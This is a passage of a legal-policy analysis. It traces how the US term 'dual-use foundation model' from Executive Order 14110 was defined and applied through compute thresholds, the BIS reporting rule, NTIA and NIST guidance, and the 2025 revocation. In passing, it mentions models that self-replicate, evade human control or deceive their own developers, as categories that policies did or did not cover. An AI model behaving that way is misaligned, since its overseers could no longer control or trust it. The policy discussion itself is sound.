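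The definition covered models with safeguards, but this only determined who had to report and did not assign fault. Companies could get credit for their safeguards in the report itself, because Section 4.2 of the order required them to report test results together with a description of what they had done "to meet safety objectives", including mitigations. The rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 kept both the modification clause and the safeguards sentence. According to Egan and colleagues, it would have required covered companies to file quarterly reports and answer follow-up questions, and the government would have kept the answers confidential. Exempting models with safeguards would have defeated the purpose, since the leading closed models all have them. The government would have received reports mostly from careless companies and learned nothing about whether the careful companies' safeguards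 worked.

That reply is convincing if reporting is the only consequence, but less so if the same definition triggers more serious ones. Egan and colleagues pointed out that the reports could inform future export controls on the models. A law that used section 3(k) to decide who needs a license, or who pays damages, would treat the two companies alike unless it had a separate provision about safeguards.

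A model that durably lacked a dangerous ability didn't meet the definition's capability element, so the definition could reward developers for filtering dangerous knowledge out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their training compute on this filtering. But a developer couldn't know how hard the ability had to be to restore. If better filtering raised the cost of restoring the missing knowledge from $50 to $50,000, the model would be much safer, but the developer still couldn't tell from the word "easily" whether it had to report.

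## The reporting duty and the computing threshold, 2023 to January 2025

In practice, section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 used a count of arithmetic operations to determine whether a company had to report to the government, so the company didn't have to decide what "easily" or "serious risk" meant. Commerce kept the count in the rule it proposed in September 2024.

### What companies had to report

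The order required companies to report the results of red-team tests based on NIST guidance, but that guidance was not due until six months after reporting had to start. In the meantime, the Federal Register text required companies to report the results of any red-team tests they had already run on four subjects: making biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop and use, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

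This list only partly matches the three examples in section 3(k). It leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as the deception of human overseers. It also covers only tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had tested nothing had no results to report. Twenty state attorneys general read section 4.2 more broadly, as a command to run the tests. Their letter appears in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson's (2024) testimony to a House subcommittee. The wording favors the narrower reading, at least for the period before NIST finished its guidance.

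A separate duty required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it.

Commerce was supposed to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, then write a "set of technical conditions" for the models and clusters covered and update it regularly. Until Commerce wrote those conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

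*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats this interim test as a second definition of "dual-use foundation model". On that view, the category for reporting purposes included every general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations and no other general-purpose model, however well it fitted section 3(k).

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the operations in a training run from two numbers that it chooses beforehand:

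training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. When a language model processes a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total, which takes 2 operations. It then measures the error in the model's prediction and works backward through the network. For each parameter, it calculates how the error would change if that parameter changed (2 more operations) and passes the error back to the previous layer (another 2). The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, such as comparing the tokens in a passage with one another, so it slightly underestimates the total for models that train on very long passages.

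Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is about a sixteenth of the threshold, and it matches the published estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

Now take a model with 20 billion parameters, the higher reading of the order's minimum size. To reach 10^26 operations, it would need

10^26 ÷ (6 × 20 × 10^9) ≈ 830 trillion tokens.

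Caputo cites an estimate that the world's stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens. A developer could repeat text or generate more, but that would be a very odd use of so much computing. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the threshold. The parameter floor was therefore almost irrelevant to the reporting duty, because any model that met the computing threshold was likely to be far above the floor.

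For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula needs the active parameter count. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would take about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Using its total of 2.8 trillion parameters would wrongly give 6 trillion tokens. Section 3(k) most naturally refers to total parameters, so a lawyer would need the total count for the definition and the active count for the threshold.

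The formula also applies to models trained on DNA. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, so the formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is 22 times the biological threshold and about 1/45 of the general one.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates how much hardware it takes to reach 10^26 operations. An NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, 10,000 of them would need about a year.

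The order's reporting threshold for computing clusters was a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, across machines in one data center with fast connections between them. At full speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for training runs. Large training runs are more likely to manage around 40% of the maximum speed, so reaching that threshold would take about a month.

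### The survey of January 2024

Commerce's 90-day deadline to start the reporting was 28 January 2024. Two days earlier, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS describes the survey in its proposed rule, published that September (Federal Register, 2024). According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, the survey appears to be what the White House meant when it announced in January that Commerce had begun to compel reports.

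A survey avoids the problem of section 3(k)'s vagueness because the agency picks the recipients, so companies don't have to work out for themselves whether the definition applies to them. But BIS could only write to companies it already knew about, so a start-up quietly preparing its first very large training run might never have received a letter.

The public can't check how well the survey worked, because the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing the answers unless the president finds that keeping them secret would harm the national defense.

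### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls the January questionnaire a "pilot survey". The proposed rule would have turned it into a permanent duty, with these steps:

1. **Notice.** By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company had to email BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either in the next six months.
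2. **Questions.** BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company had 30 days to answer.
3. **Corrections.** If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days to fix it, as many times as it took.
4. **Clarifications.** The company had seven days to answer any further questions about its responses, though it could ask for more time.
5. **Leaving the scheme.** A company with nothing new to report had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

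A company that planned in April to start a large training run in September would have had to tell BIS by 15 April, about five months before the run began. No test of dangerous capabilities could have given the government that much warning.

The duty covered US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and other nonprofits counted as companies. The duty did not cover a Chinese developer training a model in China.

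According to Mayer Brown, failing to comply carried a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine alone would have been a weak deterrent. *Legal Considerations* estimates that a training run above 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million at the time, so the maximum fine was less than 0.01% of the cost of the run. The prison term was a more serious threat, and BIS could also use legal process to compel an answer.

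BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all well-resourced technology companies. That range is strangely wide, given that BIS had surveyed the industry in January. BIS also estimated that the reports would take these companies a combined 5,000 hours a year.

The rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, the same convention that gives the 6 in the formula. Otherwise, a company could have counted the pair as one operation and halved its total. For clusters, BIS raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center.

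BIS also defined a cluster's speed as its speed "without sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut in which a chip skips some multiplications by zero. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, another law firm's analysis, gives NVIDIA's H100 chip a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is the advertised figure with sparsity and double the speed without it. At that speed, about 50,000 H100s would reach 10^20 operations per second. Without sparsity it takes about 100,000, so BIS's specification doubled the size of cluster that a company could own without reporting it.

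BIS left the 10^23 threshold for biological models to a separate survey. The proposed rule therefore would not have required a notice for a DNA model like Evo 2, although the order's interim test would have covered it.

### The definition and the trigger

The proposed rule reproduced all of section 3(k), but the duty to notify BIS applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, with no mention of dual-use foundation models. In the operative part of the rule, the term appeared only in the list of topics for BIS's follow-up questions, and BIS could ask about other topics too.

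BIS's introduction to the rule gives a different impression. It describes the requirements as intended for dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions, which suggests that a model had to meet the definition and exceed the threshold. When an agency's introduction conflicts with the text of its rule, a court would normally follow the text. On that basis there were four possible cases:

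| | More than 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets section 3(k)** | Notice required, and all the listed questions apply. Example: GPT-6.2 Astra, almost certainly | No notice. Example: a US model like Kimi K3, probably |
| **Does not meet section 3(k)** | Notice required, but the questions about dual-use foundation models don't apply. Example: a huge weather model (hypothetical) | No notice. Example: Cisco's 8-billion-parameter security model |

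GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK's hardest test network, so it fits the order's hacking example, and OpenAI very likely trained it with at least 10^26 operations. Kimi K3 is a less clear case on both counts. It once completed a simulated attack on a small company network, and its training probably stayed below the threshold unless Moonshot AI used far more text than usual.

A notice about a harmless weather model would have meant some paperwork for its developer. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold would have been much worse, because BIS might never have learned of it. Rewording section 3(k) wouldn't have helped, since the definition didn't affect who had to send a notice.

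Heim and Koessler make the best case for accepting this. They concede that computing power is only a crude proxy for risk, but argue that it is a good first filter before capability tests because cloud providers can verify it without seeing the model. The proposed rule had the filter and a set of questions, but no second stage in which a model's capabilities changed what its developer had to do.

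### Training after the first stage

The order's interim test covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, without specifying whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counted along with pre-training.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because the research linking computing power to performance measures pre-training. The later stages also used little computing power, usually around 1% of the amount used in pre-training and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. They add that a running total would be impractical because many people fine-tune the same model, often outside the company that made it.

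The argument about size has weakened since 2024. The last stages took about 8% of the final run's chip time for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model family, and the biggest developers may spend a larger share. Heim and Koessler also cite research finding that improvements made after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computing. That is a good reason to care about the later stages, but it doesn't make the number of operations they use a good measure of the improvement. Keeping a total of operations is still a practical problem for outsiders who fine-tune a model, but it is easy for the original developer.

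BIS included the later stages by defining "training" as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and it gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. But it applied the threshold to each "training run" instead of to the model as a whole. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model's total, 1.1 × 10^26, is above the order's threshold. The company could try to avoid reporting under the rule by describing the two stages as separate runs, since neither alone is above the rule's threshold.

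BIS's wording was the better choice for outsiders. A small firm that spends $100 fine-tuning a model whose original training took 2 × 10^26 operations has arguably produced another model "trained using" more than 10^26. Under BIS's rule, the firm would have had nothing to report, because its own training run is far below the threshold.

BIS's definition also leaves unclear whether the count includes the computation used to make training data. It doesn't mention synthetic data generation, which the EU AI Act expressly includes in its total, as Heim and Koessler note. The attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning raise a similar question. BIS could reasonably have called them part of the process by which a model learns, but a company close to the threshold could have disputed that.

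### What commenters asked for

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), mainly objected to the workload. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year, spread over 15 companies, comes to 333 hours each, or about two weeks of one person's time per quarter. The Chamber said its members considered the estimate too low, because a report would need input from engineers, testers, business forecasters and lawyers. It asked for annual reports. CCIA would have accepted reports every six months, and wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30.

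The groups were probably right about the hours, but annual reports would have defeated much of the purpose, because a company could plan a run, train the model and release it between reports. CCIA made a better point about security. The rule required companies to email their notices, and CCIA asked for a safer way to submit such sensitive information.

CCIA also complained that "training run" was unclear and asked for a consistent way to measure computing power. Neither group objected to the vague wording of section 3(k). They had little reason to, since the definition didn't determine which companies had to report.

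The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* went further and criticized the threshold itself. The center, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that a model trained with little computing can be more dangerous than one trained with a lot. It wanted BIS to use performance thresholds, in line with draft NIST guidelines that assess risk through capabilities. The criticism is sound, but performance thresholds could only have supplemented the computing test, because they can't cover training runs that haven't started.

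The center also worried about open-source projects, where it is often unclear who "owns" or "possesses" the weights. This ambiguity would be a serious problem at a lower threshold, but at 10^26 it would have affected hardly anyone, because informal groups of volunteers don't have $100 million for a training run.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, thought the rule required too little. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) proposed on its behalf that companies report unexpected dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them. Chaudhry also wanted BIS to receive the raw data from red-team tests, including odd results that companies might discard, along with anonymous profiles of the testers. If a model gives usable weapons advice in 1 of 1,000 attempts, its average score will look reassuring, and only the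 raw data will show the problem.

Other proposals were for a confidential channel for employees to contact BIS and a national registry of large collections of AI chips. The proposed rule relied mostly on companies to report honestly, and a registry would have helped BIS find those that failed to report. It would also have been a much bigger program than the proposed rule, under which 15 companies would email BIS a few times a year.

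### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Section 4.2 cites the Defense Production Act without naming a provision. In the proposed rule, BIS named section 705, which lets the president require reports from anyone, as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. Section 705 expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense.

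BIS based its argument on that last part. It argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know, BIS said, who was building such models and whether it should encourage more production. It also needed test results and security details, because the military can't rely on a model that fails unpredictably or that an enemy can tamper with. Finally, it had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

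Opponents had begun attacking this use of the Act before BIS published its reasoning. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) quoted Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, as saying there was no national emergency on AI. At a House Oversight subcommittee hearing in March, transcribed in *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the chairwoman, Nancy Mace, called the reporting duty executive overreach and said it was probably illegal. She also warned that a government list of the country's AI computing sites would be a target for foreign hackers. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, defended the order as a good balance between innovation and safety, but his opening statement didn't address the Act.

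Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, made the fullest legal argument. He told the subcommittee that the Act exists to increase defense production in emergencies, usually by giving government orders priority or paying for new factories. Agencies mostly use section 705 to find out where such spending is needed. The order did neither, he argued, and if anything discouraged production by putting extra duties on the largest models. He also objected that the duty had no end date and that Congress was already considering dozens of AI bills.

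The argument about emergencies is the weakest of these. The part of section 705 that BIS quotes doesn't require an emergency, and BIS has long used the section for routine industry surveys. Congress has also broadened the Act's definition of "national defense" over the years, as Nicastro (2024) explained in testimony to another House committee. The definition now includes homeland security. The Trump administration has also used the Act broadly, including to increase fuel production in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

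The objection about purpose is stronger. A count of companies and clusters is plainly a study of industrial capacity, but test results on whether a model can copy itself are harder to describe that way. BIS had to argue that those results show whether the military can safely use the model. The January survey was probably legally sound, since it resembled BIS's earlier surveys of other industries. A permanent quarterly reporting duty was more open to legal challenge.

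In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out that Biden had used only the Act's power to gather information, while Hegseth was apparently threatening to use its far more coercive power to compel companies to accept contracts. Biden's use of the Act in 2023 made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all, but it didn't settle what the government can demand.

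### How a court would have reviewed the rule

No court ruled on the reporting duty before it ended. If a company had sued after the *Loper Bright* decision of June 2024, a judge would have interpreted section 705 without having to accept BIS's reading. The words "in his discretion" would have helped the government, since courts still respect powers that Congress clearly grants under *Loper Bright*. But the judge would have decided independently whether reports on AI safety tests have enough to do with administering the Act.

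Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also skeptical when an agency claims a vast new power based on an unclear statute. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The doctrine would have been a poor fit for this rule, which required reports from at most 15 rich companies.

A dispute over the definition of "dual-use foundation model" would have gone differently from a 2011 case described in *Legal Considerations*, which concerned a statute on the energy efficiency of "small electric motors". The Energy Department had decided that a motor of up to 3 horsepower could be small, and manufacturers sued because they thought the limit was 1 horsepower. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a judge would instead decide which reading was better.

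Congress had never used the term "dual-use foundation model" in the Defense Production Act, so a judge would have been interpreting BIS's own regulation rather than a statute. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision, judges can still defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own rule if the rule is truly ambiguous and the agency has relevant expertise. BIS might therefore have had more freedom in interpreting "serious risk" than the Energy Department would now have in interpreting "small".

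BIS would rarely have needed that freedom, because it could prove that a company should have sent a notice just by showing that a training run exceeded 10^26 operations. The definition would have mattered in court if a company had sent the notice and then refused to answer the questions, arguing that its model wasn't a dual-use foundation model.

### Models above the threshold, and the end of the rule

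When BIS proposed the rule, its threshold of 10^26 operations was above "all or virtually all models in use". The largest training runs had used at most half that much computing, but Heim and Koessler report that the computing used in such runs was doubling about every six months, so the first model above the threshold was likely to appear soon.

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, just after the order ended. Epoch AI estimates that its training took more than 4 × 10^26 operations, above the order's threshold of 10^26, and much of that training must have happened while the order was in force. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, released that July, at about 5 × 10^26. The leading developers rarely publish such figures, but the size of their clusters gives a rough idea of what they can train. A cluster that only just met the order's separate test for computing clusters could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations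 in three months at 40% of its maximum speed. The leading closed models of 2026 have almost certainly all passed the 10^26 threshold.

BIS would therefore have had to decide whether to raise the threshold to keep the number of companies small, or lower it because developers were getting more out of the same amount of computing. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move it in either direction. The history of export controls suggests that BIS would have struggled to keep the threshold current. In the 1990s, the government defined a "supercomputer" by its theoretical speed, and *Legal Considerations* describes how ordinary computers kept overtaking the limit until the measure became useless. Changing a regulation usually takes several months to several years. At the growth rate Heim and Koessler report, the largest training runs would grow fourfold during an amendment process that took a year.

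BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the quarterly reporting duty never took effect. Caputo wrote soon afterward that many of the rules the order had called for remained in place until agencies rescinded them, but BIS's rule was only a proposal and had no binding force. BIS could still survey AI companies again without Executive Order 14110 or its definition in section 3(k), because its power to send surveys came from the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order.

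## Agency documents before and after the revocation

The BIS rule would have bound companies, but most other agency documents that used the term "dual-use foundation model" only gave advice. In July 2024, NTIA published a report on open-weight models, and NIST published a guide to secure software development and a first draft of guidelines on misuse. A national security memorandum followed in October. All of them took their definition from section 3(k), but the agencies sometimes applied the term to different models or dangers than the order did.

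### Exact copies with little at stake

NTIA's report was Commerce's response to section 4.6 of the order, and its glossary copies section 3(k) in full, including the safeguards sentence. NTIA then used "foundation model" as a synonym for the defined term, though it acknowledged that foundation models don't necessarily have dual-use capabilities. Under the glossary's definition, a claim that open foundation models help university researchers would apply only to models with seriously dangerous abilities, though few readers would take it that way.

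NTIA's glossary also defines a model's weights to include those of fine-tuned versions and of checkpoints, which are copies that developers save partway through training. Under that definition, a company that kept its finished model private but posted a late checkpoint would have released the model's weights.

Little depended on the loose use of "foundation model", because NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being and to monitor the risks instead. It based that advice on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what already exists. A risk counted only if it met three conditions:

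- it was larger for open models than for closed ones;
- it was larger for dual-use foundation models than for other AI models or other technology;
- it came from future models and went beyond the risk from those already released.

A model could meet every element of section 3(k) and still fail these conditions. For example, a model that could hack as well as one anyone can already download would fit the definition but add almost no marginal risk. The definition determined which models NTIA's report covered, but NTIA based its conclusions on marginal risk.

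NIST's software guide, SP 800-218A, relied even less on the definition. The guide, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024), copied section 3(k) word for word and credited the order. It adds advice on AI to NIST's general framework for writing secure software. It tells developers to protect model weights as carefully as source code, to scan models often for flaws, and to consider being ready to stop using a model at any time.

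That advice suits almost any model, and the guide covers generative AI as well as dual-use foundation models. An image generator with 2 billion parameters is much too small to meet the definition in section 3(k), but the guide still covers it as generative AI. A developer using the guide therefore does not have to decide whether its model performs at "high levels" on a dangerous task.

### Two meanings of "foundation model" in AI 800-1

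The misuse guidelines from NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute, known as AI 800-1, relied on the definition much more. The first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), gives "foundation model" two incompatible meanings. The introduction uses the term as shorthand for "dual-use foundation model". The glossary defines it separately, with the order's first four elements but not the capability element. A chatbot with 70 billion parameters and no dangerous abilities would be a foundation model according to the glossary but not according to the introduction.

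The glossary's looser meaning fitted the advice better. An early step in the guidelines was to estimate a planned model's dangerous capabilities by comparing it with existing models, which is useful to a developer who doesn't yet know whether the model will be dangerous. Under the stricter meaning, the developer would have to make this estimate before knowing whether the guidelines that recommended it applied.

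The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), adopted the stricter meaning. Its glossary defines both terms in a single entry with the full text of section 3(k), "for the purposes of these guidelines only". This removed the contradiction but made the advice circular. The circularity does little harm in voluntary guidelines, because a cautious developer can simply follow them, but it would be a serious flaw in a binding rule. BIS had avoided it by using a computing threshold.

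Both drafts kept the minimum of tens of billions of parameters, although the institute warned in each that a model's parameter count, training data and computing power are imprecise measures with an uncertain relationship to risk.

The second draft also has an entry for "model performance", which the order had left undefined. The entry describes it as a model's capability and adaptability on a new task or unfamiliar data, which need not include accuracy. A new appendix describes ways to measure performance, from multiple-choice questions to laboratory trials in which novices work with a model's help. It separates tests of absolute performance on a realistic task from comparisons with another model or a human. The appendix gives developers a much better list of methods than the order did, but the draft still does not specify how much performance is "high".

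### Which dangers the drafts covered

AI 800-1 was narrower than the order because both drafts dealt only with misuse, meaning harm that somebody causes on purpose, and left out accidents. Little in them would apply to a model that deceived its own developers without being asked to, although their glossaries repeat the order's example about evading human control. The first draft's introduction rewords that example as a risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation", which suggests a dishonest user rather than a model escaping control. The institute left deception out of the corresponding list in the second draft.

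The drafts also covered more harms than the order's examples, adding sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without consent. These harms are grave, but they fit section 3(k) poorly because it refers to "national economic security" and "national public health or safety". The institute's description of its scope drops the word "national" both times and groups everything under "public safety", which makes it easier to include harm to individuals.

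The minimum parameter count partly offset this widening by excluding some of the tools best suited to image abuse, which the institute had added to its list of harms. In a footnote to the first draft, the institute acknowledges that people can misuse smaller, specialized models, including some image generators, and that the guidelines don't cover them.

In the second draft, the institute limited the guidelines to marginal risk. The first draft had already asked developers to compare the help an attacker could get from a model with the help available from other tools, but the second made this comparison part of the guidelines' scope. This partly settles which baseline to use, though a developer still has to choose which alternatives to compare the model with.

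The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer limits on the second draft's scope. It noted that the guidelines don't help developers prevent their models from assisting unlawful discrimination.

A developer that followed the guidelines would decide in advance how much misuse risk was unacceptable, protect and test the model accordingly, and publish an account of what it had done. If the safeguards were still inadequate, the first draft suggested making major changes to the development plan or not developing the model. The second draft suggested major changes, including a delay if necessary. The guidelines were voluntary, so a developer that disagreed about whether its model was covered had nothing to appeal.

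### The criticism from ICLE

In comments on the first draft, Abbate and Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called it an important first step. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, objected to the term "dual-use foundation model" itself.

ICLE argued that virtually any tool is "dual use", which makes the term nearly meaningless as a basis for regulation. It also argued that a "definitional loophole" could bring in almost any useful AI system. Its example was encryption, which can help people avoid oversight and so seems to match the order's wording on evading human control. This is a valid criticism of the label, but an encryption program would not meet the definition in section 3(k). It has no training data and does only one job, so it fails several elements of the definition even if it helps people avoid oversight.

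ICLE also complained that the definition presumes covered models are harmful. A category meant to pick out dangerous models has to presume some danger. The complaint is fairer against the first draft's glossary, under which advice on preventing weapons development and hacking could apply to large models that can't help with either.

ICLE had a stronger point when it asked whether the draft's list of dangers was complete, because developers couldn't tell whether they also had to look for unlisted risks. The order's own list has the same problem. ICLE added that "deception" could mean very different things, since some people call political parody deceptive. ICLE created this difficulty itself, because deception matters in the order as a means of evading human control, and political parody doesn't evade anyone's control. The first draft's introduction had cut that context.

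Much of ICLE's submission concerned liability. ICLE read the draft as recommending broad liability for developers, and argued that responsibility should go to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. For example, if a hospital connects a general chatbot to its patient records without restricting who can see them, the hospital can prevent a leak far more easily than the chatbot's developer can. The principle is sensible, but the draft set no liability rule. The best argument for ICLE's concern is that the guidelines could affect liability indirectly, since a court hearing a negligence claim might treat them as evidence of what a careful developer would do.

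ICLE also criticized the draft's advice on model theft, arguing that it assumed a company guarding weights in one place. That assumption makes no sense for a project that publishes its weights. The second draft replaced the objective on theft with one on unauthorized access, followed by the words "if necessary". NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the web page announcing the second draft, describes changes to make the guidelines more useful to open-model developers. It also mentions feedback from more than 70 experts, so ICLE was probably one of many sources of feedback.

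ICLE's preferred alternative was to regulate observed harms. That works well for frequent harms such as fraud, where regulators can learn from early cases, but poorly for biological weapons, where the first case could be a catastrophe. Its second choice was NTIA's marginal-risk test, and the second draft moved toward it.

### The October 2024 memorandum

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adopted all the definitions in section 3 of the order in a single sentence, without copying out section 3(k). "Dual-use foundation model" therefore had the same meaning in the memorandum as in the order.

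The memorandum gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to issue guidance on testing dual-use foundation models and managing their risks. If the institute or another agency found that such a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would be the government's main contact with the model's developer. Neither task imposed a duty on companies.

The memorandum used a different category, the "frontier AI model", for voluntary testing before release. This means a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on public benchmarks or similar assessments. The definition sets no minimum size and does not require a model to be dangerous. That is a sensible way to choose models for testing, because officials can select one for its general ability and then find out whether it is dangerous. However, the models that qualify change over time. The best model of 2023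 was no longer near the cutting edge in 2026, but it would still be a dual-use foundation model if it met section 3(k).

The borrowed definition probably made a provision on biology and chemistry narrower than its drafters intended. The provision required federal agencies that developed and published "dual-use foundation AI models" substantially trained on biological or chemical data to adopt the institute's guidance where feasible. But a pure DNA model, such as a government version of Evo 2, would probably fail the order's requirement that a model be applicable across a wide range of contexts. Read strictly, the provision covered only models trained on a lot of biological or chemical data and enough other material to make them general-purpose. A separate definition could have included specialized models too.

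### What the orders of January 2025 did

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, which also revoked dozens of other Biden-era orders and memoranda. The new order did not replace the definition in section 3(k). It directed the heads of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review what agencies had done under the revoked documents and to rescind, replace or amend those actions where appropriate.

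Executive Order 14148 did not rescind the October 2024 memorandum. It gave the national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which ones the president should rescind.

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later, dealt only with AI. It directed the president's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review all agency policies, directives, regulations and other actions taken under Executive Order 14110 and identify any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed.

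Neither order withdrew the NTIA report or the NIST documents, and Executive Order 14179 gave agencies no instructions about the definition. The review could easily have led to different results for different documents. Guidelines that suggest delaying a model's development are a more likely target than advice on storing model weights securely, which seems unlikely to hinder American AI companies.

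### What ended and what remained

Revocation ended the duties that depended on the order, including Commerce's duty to collect reports on dual-use foundation models and NIST's duty to write guidelines about them. NTIA had no unfinished work under section 4.6 because it had published its report six months earlier.

Published guidance stayed in place unless an agency withdrew it. Booth and colleagues wrote their software guide because the order called for it, but NIST issued it under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which makes the agency responsible for federal information-security standards. Because NIST's authority came from the statute, the guide remained valid. AI 800-1 similarly cites the National AI Initiative Act, though both drafts mistakenly place the relevant provision in title 14 of the U.S. Code instead of title 15. Both documents were voluntary for companies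 before the revocation and remained so afterward.

Agency documents that had copied the definition still contained it after the order was revoked. The software guide's wording doesn't depend on the order being in force, because it only explains what the guide means by a term. While the order was in force, the president could have changed the definition for the whole executive branch by amending section 3(k), for instance to lower the minimum number of parameters. After the revocation, the copies had no common original to amend. Each agency could edit its own copy, but a change by NIST would not alter NTIA's text.

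The memorandum's definition was less secure because it relied on the text of a revoked order. Courts usually read a reference to a specific law as meaning the law's text when the reference was made, so a later repeal doesn't leave the term undefined. Officials could reasonably have read the memorandum the same way. The question was unlikely to reach a judge, since the memorandum gives nobody rights to enforce in court.

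### The term in 2025 and 2026

NIST kept working on AI 800-1 for at least a short time after the revocation. It released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. NIST's Federal Register notice, *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document*, names Executive Order 14110 in its title. NIST updated its web page about the draft on 4 February, and the page still invited comments until 15 March. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a think tank, sent its comments the day before the deadline.

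Commerce renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. NIST does not appear to have finished AI 800-1 or to have formally withdrawn or renamed it. A March 2026 update to the news article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guidelines as an active project as of August 2025. But the update also describes the comment period as still running, a year after it had closed, so it is weak evidence that anyone was working on the guidelines. NIST most likely let the draft lapse, which would make AI 800-1 the agency's last major document built around the term.

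NIST's publication record for the software guide by Booth and colleagues was still online in April 2026, and the agency's online glossary still had the full definition of "dual-use foundation model" in May 2026. The glossary entry lists the software guide as its only source and doesn't mention the order, so a reader could easily mistake the revoked order's wording for a technical definition that NIST developed itself.

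NTIA's glossary was still online in June 2026. It credited Executive Order 14110 but had no note that the order was no longer in force. That same month, the White House created a category called "covered frontier models". The category is based on classified tests rather than section 3(k), so it did not provide a new source for older copies of the definition.

A contract can still give the copied definition legal force. Suppose a bank's contract bars a supplier from using any "dual-use foundation model, as defined in NIST's glossary". The clause would bind the supplier despite the revocation, because the supplier signed the contract. But if the two sides disagreed about whether a model "could be easily modified", they would have no official guidance on what "easily" means, and a judge would have to decide.

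## Bills that reused the wording, 2023 to 2026

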